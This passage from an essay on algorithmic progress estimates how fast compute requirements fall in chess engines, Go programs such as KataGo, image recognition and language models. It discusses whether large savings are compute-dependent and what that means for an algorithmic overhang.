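Researchers try to measure similar savings in compute for language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, which cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to a fiftieth in about three and a half years. Falling hardware prices reduce the cost further. The estimate is now two years old, and the same paper warns that progress could speed up once AI systems do more of the research.

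This table converts the savings discussed above into yearly rates. A 32-fold saving over eight years, for example, is 32^(1/8), or about 1.5 times a year. The image-recognition figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which reports a 44-fold saving since AlexNet in 2012.

| Comparison | Compute for | Total saving | Period | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
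| Chess, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | Playing | 800 times | About 25 years | 1.3 times |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | Playing | 32 times | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Image recognition since AlexNet | Training | 44 times | 7 or 8 years | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| Go, KataGo's June 2019 run to its 2020 run | Training | 1.4 times | About half a year | 2 times |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | Training | | | 3 times |
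| Go, AlphaGo Zero's short run to KataGo | Training | 15 times (est.) | 20 months | 5 times |
| Go, ELF to KataGo, dated from the AlphaGo Zero paper | Training | 50 times | 20 months | 10 times |

The two largest rates cover the months right after a breakthrough, and KataGo's savings came much more slowly over the next half-year. That pattern fits a modest algorithmic overhang, in which people find the easy savings soon after a new method appears. The rates also depend heavily on the starting date. Facebook seems to have trained its final network around October 2018, and dating the factor of 50 from then would give a rate of about 350 times a year, which would be a poor basis for forecasts.

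Josephson's essay is about where such savings come from. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted improvements to language models into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even hurt, until the model is large. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is compute-dependent. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only later.

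The team then added several improvements to a small language model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. For each improvement, they measured how much more compute the model would need to reach the same prediction error without it. Without the three compute-independent improvements together, it would need about 3.5 times as much. Josephson estimated from the literature that compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more, with the transformer the largest. He guessed that such advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain. Nearly all the ones his team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so that share depends heavily on one invention.

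His distinction matters for the overhang argument because, if the largest savings appear only at large scale, a small group can't find them, and a method that needs little compute may be discoverable only by companies that already have a lot of it. Wu's results are evidence against this for Go, since he found his techniques with fewer than 30 processors. But global pooling had little effect early in his runs and more later, so someone who tested it for only a few hours might have dropped it.

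Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, objected to Josephson's conclusion. He argued that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 processors, far more than an independent researcher has. If both are right, perhaps a few dozen well-funded groups could achieve such savings, but a future developer like Pascutto or Wu could not.

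The closest parallel to KataGo among language models is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips, reported using 2.8 million processor-hours for its final training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many, 30.8 million, on more powerful processors. Josephson credits the difference to several improvements in how the model works, most of them compute-dependent. As with ELF and KataGo, the ratio depends on how efficient the baseline was, and it leaves out the experiments before the final run.

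The published estimates differ mainly because they measure different things:

- **The level held fixed.** A saving at an old, weak level includes small models that use every later trick. A saving at the frontier includes only what already works at full scale, and nobody can yet measure how cheap today's best results will become.
- **The scale of the test.** Josephson's factor of 3.5 comes from a small model, so it leaves out whatever a larger one would have gained.
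- **The kind of gain.** His team measured the error in predicting text and kept the data fixed. It did not count later training stages, better data, or methods that let a model think longer before it answers. An estimate based on a skill, such as solving programming problems, would include some of these and would probably come out higher.

None of this puts a limit on future savings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured by the computation a human brain has done by adulthood, and expects the true limit to be well beyond the brain. But room for improvement is not an overhang, because the distance to the limit shows only how much less compute training could one day need, not whether the methods are two years away, as they were for Wu, or twenty, as they were for programmers in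 Deep Blue's time.
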